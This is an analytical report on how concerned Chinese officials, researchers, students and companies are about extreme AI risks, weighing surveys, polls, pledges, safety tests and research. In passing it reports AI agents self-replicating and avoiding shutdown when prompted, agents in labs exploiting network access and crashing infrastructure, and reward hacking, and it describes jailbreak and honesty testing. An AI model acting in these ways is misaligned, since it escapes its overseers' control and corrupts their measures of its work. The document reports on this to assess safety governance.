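Some foreign analysts think these positions serve mainly to restrain or embarrass the United States. Kania links them to the PLA's idea of legal warfare, in which a country uses law to constrain an opponent and deny it legitimacy. She suggests that China may hope its support for a ban will put pressure on the militaries of democracies, where public opinion matters more. The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* criticises the 2021 paper more mildly, saying that Beijing wanted to present itself as a responsible power.

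China's defence ministry has used the risks of military AI to criticise the United States. After reports that the Pentagon had asked American companies for unrestricted access to their AI, ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned against letting algorithms "determine life and death", according to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*. He also opposed any country's use of AI to achieve absolute military dominance. Meanwhile, the PLA has been buying AI widely. A CSET study drew on 2,857 AI-related Chinese defence contract notices from 2023 and 2024, and one of the researchers called the ambition shown in the notices surprising.

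The contracts are strong evidence that China is not holding back from military AI in general. They are weaker evidence that its officials don't fear accidents, because a country can fear accidents with a weapon and still buy it for fear that its rival will have it first. China's 2019 defence white paper, which Kania (2020) quotes, warned of a "growing technological generation gap". *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS, applies a standard theory from international relations called the security dilemma. In this theory, each side arms to protect itself, the other side takes this as a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. If she is right, Chinese officials could sincerely want to avoid an arms race and still take part in one.

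China's wish to restrain the United States doesn't show that its concern is insincere either. The Chinese writers covered in CSET's first study feared American AI above all, and a government that shared their fear would naturally try to limit it. A better test would be whether China accepts a limit that burdens its own military, such as a ban on the second drone or foreign inspection of its weapons. None of its published positions on military AI goes that far. The United States is poorly placed to criticize China for this, since it rejected even the idea of a ban in 2018.

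Chinese fears of accidents with military AI are more credible than China's offer of restraint, because officials expressed those fears in private, specialists repeated them in journals for Chinese readers, and the Party has its own reasons to want weapons it can control. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, reach a similar view after examining official, military and academic writing. They found an active debate about ethics in which human control means Party-led control and state sovereignty counts for more than universal rules. They also think Chinese actors keep their positions deliberately ambiguous to leave room for both international cooperation and national security.

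A treaty that would remove the ambiguity seems unlikely soon. Carol Yang reported in the South China Morning Post that Robin Geiss, who directs the United Nations' disarmament research institute, said as much in a lecture at Tsinghua. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao suggests that China and the United States start more modestly by exploring confidence-building measures on military AI and cyber stability.

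## How widely concern is shared: surveys and interviews

Few researchers have surveyed people in China about AI's more extreme dangers, so it is hard to know how many people there share the fears in military writers' articles and well-known scientists' warnings. Pollsters mostly ask the general public whether AI is good or bad overall.

The most detailed study is of students. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. Many graduates of these universities become influential, so the students' views may matter more to policy than those of most people their age.

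### The student survey of April 2024

The survey ran from 18 to 20 April 2024. Students found it on "Treehole", an online platform that each university restricts to its current students, and received 3 to 20 yuan for answering. Students chose whether to take part, so the sample wasn't random and may overrepresent those interested in AI. About 60 per cent of respondents were men, which Corvino and Li thought was close to the true share, although neither university publishes that figure.

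Eighty per cent of the students agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. Men were somewhat more optimistic than women, at 83 per cent against 76. Eighty-five per cent of students agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. The overall figures of 80 and 85 per cent may be a little high because people tend to agree with statements in polls, but the margins are too wide for that tendency to explain them.

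About 61 per cent of the students disagreed with the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States," 26 per cent agreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure. (The summary at the top of the article misprints the first figure as 7 per cent; the body gives the correct figure, 60.7.) The result is more convincing because people tend to agree with survey statements, and most of the students disagreed with this one.

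The wording is ambiguous, though. A student could disagree because she thinks cooperation is necessary, or because she expects AI to be unsafe even if the two countries cooperate. Since so few students expected AI to do more harm than good, most who disagreed probably thought cooperation was necessary. But their answers don't show whether they thought it would be enough, or what kind they wanted.

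Corvino and Li modelled several questions on a 2023 poll of American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which allows a rough comparison.

| Question | Students in Beijing, April 2024 | American adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause large AI systems for six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against |
| Government regulation of AI | 85% for, 6% against | 70% for, 21% against |
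| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agree, 33% disagree | 67% think it at least moderately likely |
| Little or no worry about AI in daily life | 49% | 72% |

Almost a third of the students said they worried about AI's effects on their own lives (last row), which doesn't fit the usual picture of Chinese people as unworried about AI compared with Americans. Perhaps they were thinking about finding a job, but Corvino and Li didn't ask why.

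The table compares students at elite universities with adults of all ages and levels of education, so it is not a sound comparison of the two nations. The students also answered about a year later, when the open letter calling for a pause was no longer news. A better comparison would ask students at Tsinghua and at an American university such as MIT the same questions in the same month.

Political pressure may have affected some answers. The students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that the questions on regulation and cooperation had political implications. On both topics, most students gave the answer the Chinese government would prefer. But support for regulation was also high in the United States, at between 55 and 82 per cent in polls, depending on the wording, so the Chinese figure could be high even without political pressure.

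### Why AI ranked last in one list and near the top in another

Corvino and Li asked the students to rank the most likely causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from people's, came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. The students also ranked the risks of AI by how much each concerned them. Surveillance or loss of privacy received the most first-choice votes, with 27 per cent, followed by existential risk. Misinformation, inequality, political tension and bias ranked lower, and the welfare of AI systems came last.

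These results don't necessarily conflict, because the students were ranking different things. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction compared with other threats, while the other asked how concerning extinction was compared with other risks of AI. A student could consider nuclear war the most likely cause of extinction and AI the least likely, yet still find extinction by AI more concerning than a biased hiring program because it would be so much worse.

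The causes on the list also overlap. A student who feared that AI would help terrorists create a deadly virus could reasonably have put this fear under "pandemics", and a student who feared a false alarm from military software could have put it under "nuclear war". The low rank of misaligned AI is therefore little evidence of how much students worried about those dangers. The low rank also isn't unique to China. When Rethink Priorities asked American adults a nearly identical question, AI came last there too.

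A ranking also can't show how worried anyone is, since someone with no fears still has to put something first. Corvino and Li asked separately whether AI could eventually threaten the human race. Only 17 per cent of students thought it could, 64 per cent thought it could not, and 19 per cent were neutral or unsure.

A minority of that size could largely explain why existential risk came second in first-choice votes. Surveillance took 27 per cent of those votes, leaving the other six risks an average of about 12 per cent each. If most of the worried students put existential risk first, it would easily have beaten that average. When Corvino and Li counted every position in the rankings, not just the first, existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation, as one would expect if a fairly small group cared about it a great deal and many others ranked it low.

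The 17 per cent needs some caution because the question and the reported answers don't quite match. Students were asked how *worried* they were, but Corvino and Li report how many agreed that the threat was *possible*. A student who considered the threat possible but remote could have answered either way. In the American YouGov poll that they followed, respondents judged how *likely* AI was to cause extinction, and 44 per cent said very or somewhat likely. The American figures fell when Rethink Priorities added time limits to the question. The American public was probably more worried than these students, but the questions differ too much for a reliable estimate of the gap.

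Surveillance came first among the students' fears, and this is the result that fits least well with the idea that they said only what was safe. Some may have been thinking of advertisers and shopping apps, but others must have known that the state also runs cameras and monitors the internet. At least on this question, many were willing to name a fear that could embarrass the government.

### What surveys of researchers can and can't show

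AI researchers' opinions on loss of control would be the most informative, but the surveys of them are worse than the student survey. Zeng Yi, who told the Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, ran two of the few such surveys in China.

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, March 2023) reports a survey of students and scholars, mostly young or middle-aged, in AI-related fields. According to Corvino and Li, 76 per cent believed that strong AI could be achieved, and most didn't expect it before 2050. They also say that around 90 per cent expected it only "after 2120". That seems doubtful, because it would be odd to report merely that most ruled it out before 2050 if 90 per cent thought it was a century away. Corvino and Li give no figures for whether respondents thought strong AI *should* be built, which would be a better measure of concern.

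Wording explains part of the gap between the 76 per cent and the 50 per cent of students who thought AI would become more intelligent than people. The survey that produced the 76 per cent figure used "strong AI" to cover AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, so participants could say yes while expecting only the least advanced of the three. People also agree more readily that something *could* happen than that it *will*.

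Zeng's centres ran the other survey within two weeks of the open letter of March 2023. By 4 April, 566 people across most of China's provinces had completed an anonymous online questionnaire, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). About 92 per cent already knew about "giant AI models", so the respondents were not typical of the public. Zeng had signed the letter, and people who follow his work may have been more likely to respond.

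Even in this group, support for a pause was low. According to Corvino and Li, 27 per cent supported the letter's proposed pause on systems beyond GPT-4, and under 6 per cent supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. Yet 91 per cent wanted an ethics and safety framework to be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Similarly, 85 per cent of the students surveyed a year later wanted regulation, while 35 per cent wanted a pause. Support for safety in general is almost universal in these surveys, but it falls sharply when safety would require giving something up.

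In a 2016 survey, published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would outperform people at every task. The median forecast was 28 years among those who had taken their first degree in China and 76 years among those who had taken it in the United States. The Chinese forecast, which falls in the mid-2040s, is earlier than most of Zeng and Sun's participants expected, but the two groups weren't alike. Researchers who publish at top international conferences are a small elite, and many of those with Chinese degrees were probably working abroad. Ten years later the forecasts are mainly of historical interest, but they suggest that Chinese-trained researchers haven't always been the more sceptical group, though the critics of language models might give that impression.

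The largest recent survey doesn't settle how widely concern is shared. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from researchers who had published AI papers, collected in June and July 2024. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the replies. Malicious use came first at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. About 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control.

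This result is very weak evidence about views in China. Of the 3,765 respondents who named the country they worked in, about 300 (8 per cent) said China, and O'Donovan and colleagues do not report their answers separately. Even if they did, 3 per cent of 300 is nine people, too few for a reliable comparison with any other group. The questionnaire was available only in English, which probably excluded some researchers who publish mainly in Chinese, and fewer than one in twelve of the people invited completed it.

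The question also undercounts concern about extinction, because each person could name only one main worry. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might still write "misinformation", which is already happening. In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, and those who did were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Chinese researchers' views of AGI therefore probably affect how much they worry, so a separate breakdown for China would be especially useful.

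### What polls of the public measure

Polls of the Chinese public are larger and more frequent, and nearly all show optimism about AI. In 2022 the polling company Ipsos found that 78 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, the highest share of any country it polled, against 35 per cent in the United States. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne-led study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, put the shares at 69 per cent in China and 35 per cent in the United States, according to The New York Times. The newest cross-country comparison, in Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, found that more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents and fewer than 45 per cent of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, according to Asterisk.

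The Chinese figures range from 69 to over 85 per cent, but the pollsters used different questions and samples, so this range is not good evidence that opinion changed. The gap with the United States is at least 34 points in every poll, which is large enough that it is probably real.

It is less clear whom these polls represent. In KPMG's survey, 93 per cent of Chinese employees said they intentionally used AI at work. In a University College London survey released in May 2026, 96 per cent of Chinese respondents used AI at work every week, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). These rates are implausibly high for a population that includes hundreds of millions of farmers, builders, drivers, shop assistants and pensioners. The respondents were probably disproportionately office workers with good internet access, who have a reason to like AI if it helps them with their jobs.

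This matters most for unemployment. In the London survey, fewer than 10 per cent of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make jobs harder to find, and about a third expected it to create more high-skilled work. By then, though, policy advisers and officials had become much more concerned about jobs. They may have been thinking of a minority of workers, or the survey may have missed the people most at risk. The Wuhan taxi drivers who complained about robotaxis in 2024, for example, would be easy to miss in a sample where nearly everyone uses AI at work.

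Chinese people have also expressed more worry when asked about particular harms. Around 2018, the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent's research arm surveyed 8,000 people. Soo reported in *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* that three in four saw AI as a threat to their privacy. About a third saw it as a threat to their jobs, according to Lifeboat Foundation's excerpt of the article. That figure can't be compared directly with the 10 per cent of 2026, because a threat to one's present job isn't the same as difficulty in finding a new one. People who thought AI threatened their privacy also saw great potential in it, so optimism about AI in general doesn't rule out specific fears.

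Ding has long doubted that there is an "enthusiasm gap" between the two countries. In ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence [人工智障]*, he pointed out that 20 per cent of Chinese respondents to the 2019 World Risk Poll answered "don't know" when asked about AI. He also cited a survey on facial recognition in which 17 per cent of Chinese respondents supported private companies using it, compared with 30 per cent of Americans. He concluded that he didn't know whether the Chinese public was more optimistic.

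More recent polls make that degree of doubt harder to maintain, at least about general attitudes. But his examples show how much the answers depend on the question. Neither general optimism nor dislike of face scanners is evidence of what people think about loss of control, since a person can believe that AI does more good than harm and still see a small chance of disaster. The polls since 2022 haven't supplied that evidence either.

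### Interviews and collected statements

Interviews can show the reasons behind an answer, but not how many people share it. In June 2026 Will Knight of WIRED visited laboratories and companies in China and attended a large AI conference in Beijing's Zhongguancun district. He described the conference in *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*, mentioning sessions on subjects from recursive self-improvement to humanoid robots.

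The headline is more dramatic than what he later said on the magazine's podcast. Safety, especially the safety of agents, was a major theme of the conference, and the researchers he met shared Americans' worries that hackers would misuse AI systems or that the systems would get out of control. But he found people in China less excited about AGI and more interested in making AI useful. After their experience with OpenClaw, companies wanted agents that behaved predictably. Some Chinese researchers warned that fast, opaque trading systems could cause a financial crash.

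The most alarming phrase from the conference, that AI doesn't need a "Chernobyl moment", came from an American, Stephen Casper of MIT. Later coverage can obscure this. *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), a Polish article from Spider's Web, puts the phrase in its headline and presents the fear as shared on both sides of the Pacific. Knight suggested such a moment might be a market crash or an agent on a hacking spree, and he thought this concerned people more than AI taking over.

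Some of the people Knight met were researching AI escaping control. Later that summer he visited a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai who studies whether AI agents will copy themselves to other computers, look for resources and avoid attempts to stop them. Knight reports that models will do this with a little prompting. The professor wants to learn how to prevent it.

Knight's account seems to conflict with that of Graylin and colleagues, who found a month later that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities. The most likely explanation is that they met different people. Academics who speak at a conference session on agent safety have chosen the subject, while a company's staff mostly work on its products. Knight's interviews are good evidence that worry about agents is now respectable among Chinese researchers, but not that it is typical.

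In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) studied opinion through public statements by prominent Chinese and American figures. To find the Chinese statements, they searched for the usual term for AGI and then for related words such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They concluded that experts in both countries were concerned about intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control.

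Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and say they weren't trying to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. A search like this could find as much concern in a country where 5 per cent of experts are worried as in one where 60 per cent are. Their sample is also small. The Chinese half contains 12 quotations, of which four come from Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and three from a single TC260 document. They call the Chinese scholars who fear existential risk an "influential minority", which may well be right, but they couldn't have learned it from these quotations.

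In 2024, TC260 set security requirements for generative AI. Alongside the usual limits on political content, it told service providers to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The requirements don't show how much the drafters worried about such models.

Political limits on speech make public statements even harder to interpret. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, prominent people in China sometimes act as mouthpieces, repeating a message whether or not they agree with it. Surveys can keep respondents anonymous, but they rarely reach the people who make decisions.

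### Officials and the missing samples

Nobody has published a survey of a representative sample of Chinese officials, and the government seems unlikely to let a foreigner conduct one. Sheehan's informal ranking of risks draws on too few people to substitute for such a survey. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a guest recalls asking people involved in Chinese policy about AI safety in September 2025. They told him that it was on the agenda but that they didn't yet know what they thought. This account is secondhand and covers only a few people, but their answer sounds candid, because an official trying to impress a visitor would have claimed a firmer position.

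The rest of the evidence comes from documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* infers from them that the authorities consider loss of control serious enough to plan for. It notes that TC260's September 2025 framework added the idea of a sudden "leap" in AI's intelligence to its earlier warning about loss of control. In November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might develop goals contrary to human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

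Documents like these show what the Party is willing to publish and what some officials are planning for, but not how many officials are worried. A committee can approve a sentence about human survival even if most of its members think the danger is remote.

Students at two elite Chinese universities were optimistic about AI in April 2024. Most didn't expect it to threaten humanity, but they doubted that it would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The part of the wider Chinese public that pollsters reach likes AI much more than Americans do, but there is no good measure of what the public thinks about loss of control. Some Chinese researchers, including very senior ones, are concerned about extreme risks, but it is unknown whether 5 per cent of researchers share that concern or 50 per cent.

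The lack of a representative sample of researchers is the easiest of these gaps to close. O'Donovan and colleagues used an English questionnaire, offered no payment, and got roughly 300 replies from people working in China. A team that wrote in Chinese to authors at Chinese institutions and guaranteed anonymity could probably get many more. The survey should ask respondents how likely they think loss of control is, what worries them most, and whether they would accept slower development to reduce the danger.

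## Whether stated concern has changed what Chinese institutions and companies do

Researchers can tell a pollster that they would accept slower development without giving anything up, so their employers' actions are better evidence. Since 2023, Chinese officials, institutes and companies have signed safety declarations, founded a national association, tested models and published research on making AI safer. Fear of dangerous AI would explain all of these actions, but some could come mainly from a wish to take part in international meetings.

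### A test for sincerity

Companies and officials who are sincerely concerned about AI safety should be willing to accept some disadvantages for its sake. A worried company would sometimes hold back a model until it had finished testing, pay for safety staff, and publish results that embarrassed it. A worried government would require tests that a model could fail. Both would do some of this within China and in Chinese, where few foreigners would notice. A company or ministry that cared mainly about its reputation abroad would prefer statements without obligations, bodies that exist to meet foreigners, and general descriptions of good practice.

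Acts that require a sacrifice are better evidence of sincere concern than pledges, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a company is sincerely worried. Worried companies sign a safety pledge 95 per cent of the time, and unworried ones that want a good reputation sign 90 per cent of the time. A signature then raises the probability of sincerity only to 51 per cent. Now suppose that 30 per cent of worried companies delay a release for safety's sake, against 5 per cent of unworried ones. A delay raises the probability to 86 per cent. The absence of a delay lowers it only to 42 per cent, because most worried companies wouldn't have delayed either.

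A company may delay a model because it lacks chips, or test one because the censors demand it, and neither action shows that the company fears a catastrophe. A scientist can also be sincerely concerned about AI safety but lack the power to make a ministry or a company spend anything on it.

### Bletchley and the association that followed

Britain invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite considerable controversy. China joined the United States, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries in signing a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui told the opening session that AI must stay under human control and that developing countries needed more representation.

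Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) called the signature a sign of "growing convergence" among the major powers. Concordia AI's chief executive had attended the summit, and the organization's work benefits from such contacts. By the test above, the signature shows very little because, as Sheehan pointed out, it required nothing new of China. China gave up only its usual preference for discussing such matters at the United Nations.

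*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to trace how the Bletchley summit led to CnAISDA, China's AI safety institute. Britain and the United States announced their own institutes there, and some well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. The idea surfaced publicly at a Beijing conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists welcomed it. Over the next few months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent one. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a national research network.

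CnAISDA appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris, though MIRI's memo dates its founding to June. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, and it uses a Tsinghua address and phone number. The most surprising member is CCID, an industrial development centre under the industry ministry that also coordinates China's semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may provide administrative support or represent development interests.

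The association imposes no requirements on developers, and as of June 2025 it didn't test models, although several of its members did. Its main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its exact relationship with the state was unclear, but in July 2025 an official from the economic planning agency said its founders had acted "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) called this the first public confirmation by an official.

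A desire for standing explains most of this better than fear of catastrophe does, and Singer and colleagues think the government's support came mainly from wanting to take part in global discussions. They find the experts' concern more convincing, and the timing supports them, because foreign governments were losing interest in catastrophic risk by early 2025. When France and India announced institutes that January, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. A group that wanted only foreign approval could have followed them, but CnAISDA returned to the dangers that had motivated the first institutes.

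### What companies have promised

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, made the most demanding early promise. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it was the only mainland Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish, by the Paris summit, the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Outsiders can check whether a company has published its thresholds, so Zhipu risked some embarrassment if it didn't.

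The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, grades companies on safety and favours strict limits on them. Its December *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risk, though reviewers thought companies' disclosures still fell short. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks by July 2026. The institute also graded Alibaba and DeepSeek in that edition, so their absence from the list suggests they had not published one. It didn't grade Z.ai, so nothing can be inferred from that company's absence. The institute thought the five frameworks had "weak teeth", and noted that the companies published them as American and European legal deadlines were approaching.

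Seventeen Chinese companies signed the domestic pledge of December 2024, which a state-backed industry alliance organised. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, quote its central promise, to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public". The signatories also agreed to keep testing their models after release. But they didn't say what test result would stop a release, so a company could find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking the pledge.

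CAICT and CnAISDA released a new version in July 2025. Companies now promised to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", which the text didn't define, and the drafters dropped the original's references to agents and robots. They added a seventh commitment, to take part in global dialogues on AI safety, as one would expect from companies seeking standing abroad. Five more companies signed, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, which are not among the companies most likely to cause a catastrophe. CAICT put summaries of 43 common practices on a website, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show what any one company did.

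### What companies publish and hold back

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, has made the largest count of Chinese safety disclosures. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found a published, model-specific safety result for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine of those results were available by launch. The count included results on privacy, toxicity and resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards), as well as dangerous capabilities.

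The percentage makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. Arab48, an Arabic news site, explains that the researchers didn't count a main model's result for its other sizes and versions. A developer that tested its best model thoroughly and released it in ten sizes would score 10 per cent. The count also begins in 2021, when few models could do much harm. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies and gave no comparable figure for American companies.

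Another of its findings, which doesn't depend on how versions are counted, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches. This gap is a reason to doubt Chinese companies' concern, but it also counts against the idea that they mainly want foreign approval, since a safety report would be a fairly easy way to get it.

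Some companies may test their models in private. DeepSeek has reportedly checked its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results, according to Zhang and colleagues. If so, it ran tests that earned it no public credit, which is better evidence of concern than its signature on the 2024 pledge. But outsiders can't tell what DeepSeek found, or whether it changed a model as a result.

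Chinese developers have also admitted in their technical papers to problems with their models. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute surveyed these papers after American companies disclosed that their agents had attacked outside systems. His survey, *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, reports that agents in Chinese laboratories had exploited network access and sometimes crashed internal infrastructure. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in June that reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task, was inevitable under sustained training towards an imperfect goal. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment or harming anyone else's systems.

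The closest example of a delayed release comes from Z.ai. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the company was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages, which usually loses a company business because some users have to wait. Z.ai was probably careful because the model can find flaws in software. The company also kept a public list of flaws the model had found, all of which it said were already known. It later took the list down and said it would report future findings through state databases. Colville concludes that even a laboratory that wants to be open depends on the government's permission.

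In October Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that the developer of Kimi, a rival to GLM, was limiting the model's use for cyberattacks. Such steps take more effort than signing a statement, but they don't necessarily show that the companies fear losing control of AI. Hackers threaten Chinese companies and government networks today, so a developer has ordinary reasons to keep its model from helping them.

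### Tests that can fail a model

The tests that Chinese regulators require before a chatbot's launch mainly concern content, and the standard behind them sets numerical pass marks. Officials know how to write a binding test, but they haven't written one for deception or help with biological weapons. This is probably the strongest evidence against the view that the state has acted on its fear of catastrophe. The law scholar Zhang Linghan told an interviewer that regulation of frontier AI in China didn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It depended mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

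Officials could fairly argue for starting with voluntary tests, because it is harder to measure whether a model would deceive its operators than to count forbidden answers. CAICT has run some voluntary tests. In July 2025 it reported on 15 models that write code, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low, and one as "controllable", the safest grade. Ding later wrote that he had missed these tests when he described the benchmark as narrowing to hallucination.

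CAICT clearly doesn't pass everything, so its tests are more than a formality. In another case, it found that a Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it. But CAICT anonymises most of its results, so customers can't tell which models to avoid, and the developer of an unsafe model loses little. Companies volunteer for the tests and can earn certificates, which gives them a commercial reason to take part.

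CAICT's plans for the first half of 2026 included only some of the categories it had added to its benchmark in February. Its first results concerned agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many failed to refuse unsafe tasks. Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would publish results for the full range of frontier risks.

Officials have also made emergency plans that cover AI, though few foreigners noticed. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI safety/security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September, TC260 issued a guide for companies that sets out four levels of severity for such incidents. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. They have a reason to read the documents this way, because they want regulators to make companies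 adopt safety thresholds. Still, the plan had little value as publicity abroad, which makes it somewhat better evidence of official concern than China's participation in the Bletchley summit.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in July 2025, is the most detailed Chinese plan for stopping a dangerous model. It covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Under the framework, a developer first tries to predict what a planned model will be able to do, then tests it before release and monitors it afterwards. A model that crosses a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release. If a model crosses a "red line", for example by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, the developer should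 suspend its development or release.

The lab's researchers tried the method on 18 leading models and found that none had crossed a red line. The framework has the stopping rule that the companies' pledge lacks. However, it is meant as a model for other developers, and none of them has to follow it. Shanghai AI Lab gives something up by following it, since the lab trains models itself, but it has less to lose from a suspended release than Alibaba or DeepSeek does. If one of those companies adopted the framework and set its own thresholds, that would be much stronger evidence that concern has changed what companies do.

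### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform shows how the models have changed. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers around the world. Concordia AI tested their models on public benchmarks for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each field, it scored how capable each model was and how well its safeguards worked, then combined the scores into a risk index, which is highest for very capable models with weak safeguards.

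*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that over a year, the highest risk index any model worldwide had reached rose by 31 per cent in cyberattacks, 38 per cent in biology, 17 per cent in chemistry and 50 per cent in loss of control. Among Chinese models, the index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, but the summary reports no fall in loss of control. Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. Among American models, the index stayed low throughout for GPT and Claude, but loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, so the results don't divide neatly by country.

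The fall in the index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax is fairly good evidence that their practices changed. Their newer models were presumably more capable, so the index probably fell because the safeguards had improved. But on a test of 31 jailbreak methods, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

Loss of control is harder to test for, so the evidence on it is weaker. Concordia AI relied partly on an honesty benchmark, reasoning that a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80, and 30 per cent scored below 50. A model with no plan to escape can still fail such a test because its developer rewarded pleasing answers.

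In its report for early 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is roughly what we would expect if developers were responding more to criminals and regulators than to Yao's and Zeng's warnings. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, and in August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Such indices rise with capability even when safeguards stay the same, so the increase doesn't show that developers became more careless.

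Concordia AI has a stake in the results, because it helped write the framework it wants developers to adopt and alarming results draw attention to its work. But it also reported that two American model families were consistently the safest, which an organisation that wanted to flatter China would not have done.

### Safety research and the money behind it

Chinese researchers now publish much more on the safety of frontier AI. Concordia AI counted an average of six papers a month over seven months of 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six. It included only papers on large models or AI for science to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It also identified 11 groups with a senior researcher who had guided at least three such papers. Most were at universities, but one was at ByteDance.

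Some of this work deals directly with extreme risks. Shanghai AI Lab wrote more than 200 test questions on topics such as biological harm and malware, and researchers at Tianjin University tested models for power-seeking. Alignment was the most popular subject. Few papers tried to explain how large models work internally, although Liu and colleagues had recommended such research in 2021.

The papers are better evidence of interest than a signature, because a paper takes months of skilled work and its main readers are other researchers. But all research on large models grew after ChatGPT, and safety papers may simply have grown with it. Their share of all Chinese research on large models would be a better measure than the monthly count. Much alignment research also makes chatbots more useful, so a company can have reason to fund it even if it isn't worried about catastrophe. Concordia AI has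 continued its series of reports on AI safety in China and published the latest, the 2026 edition, on 14 July.

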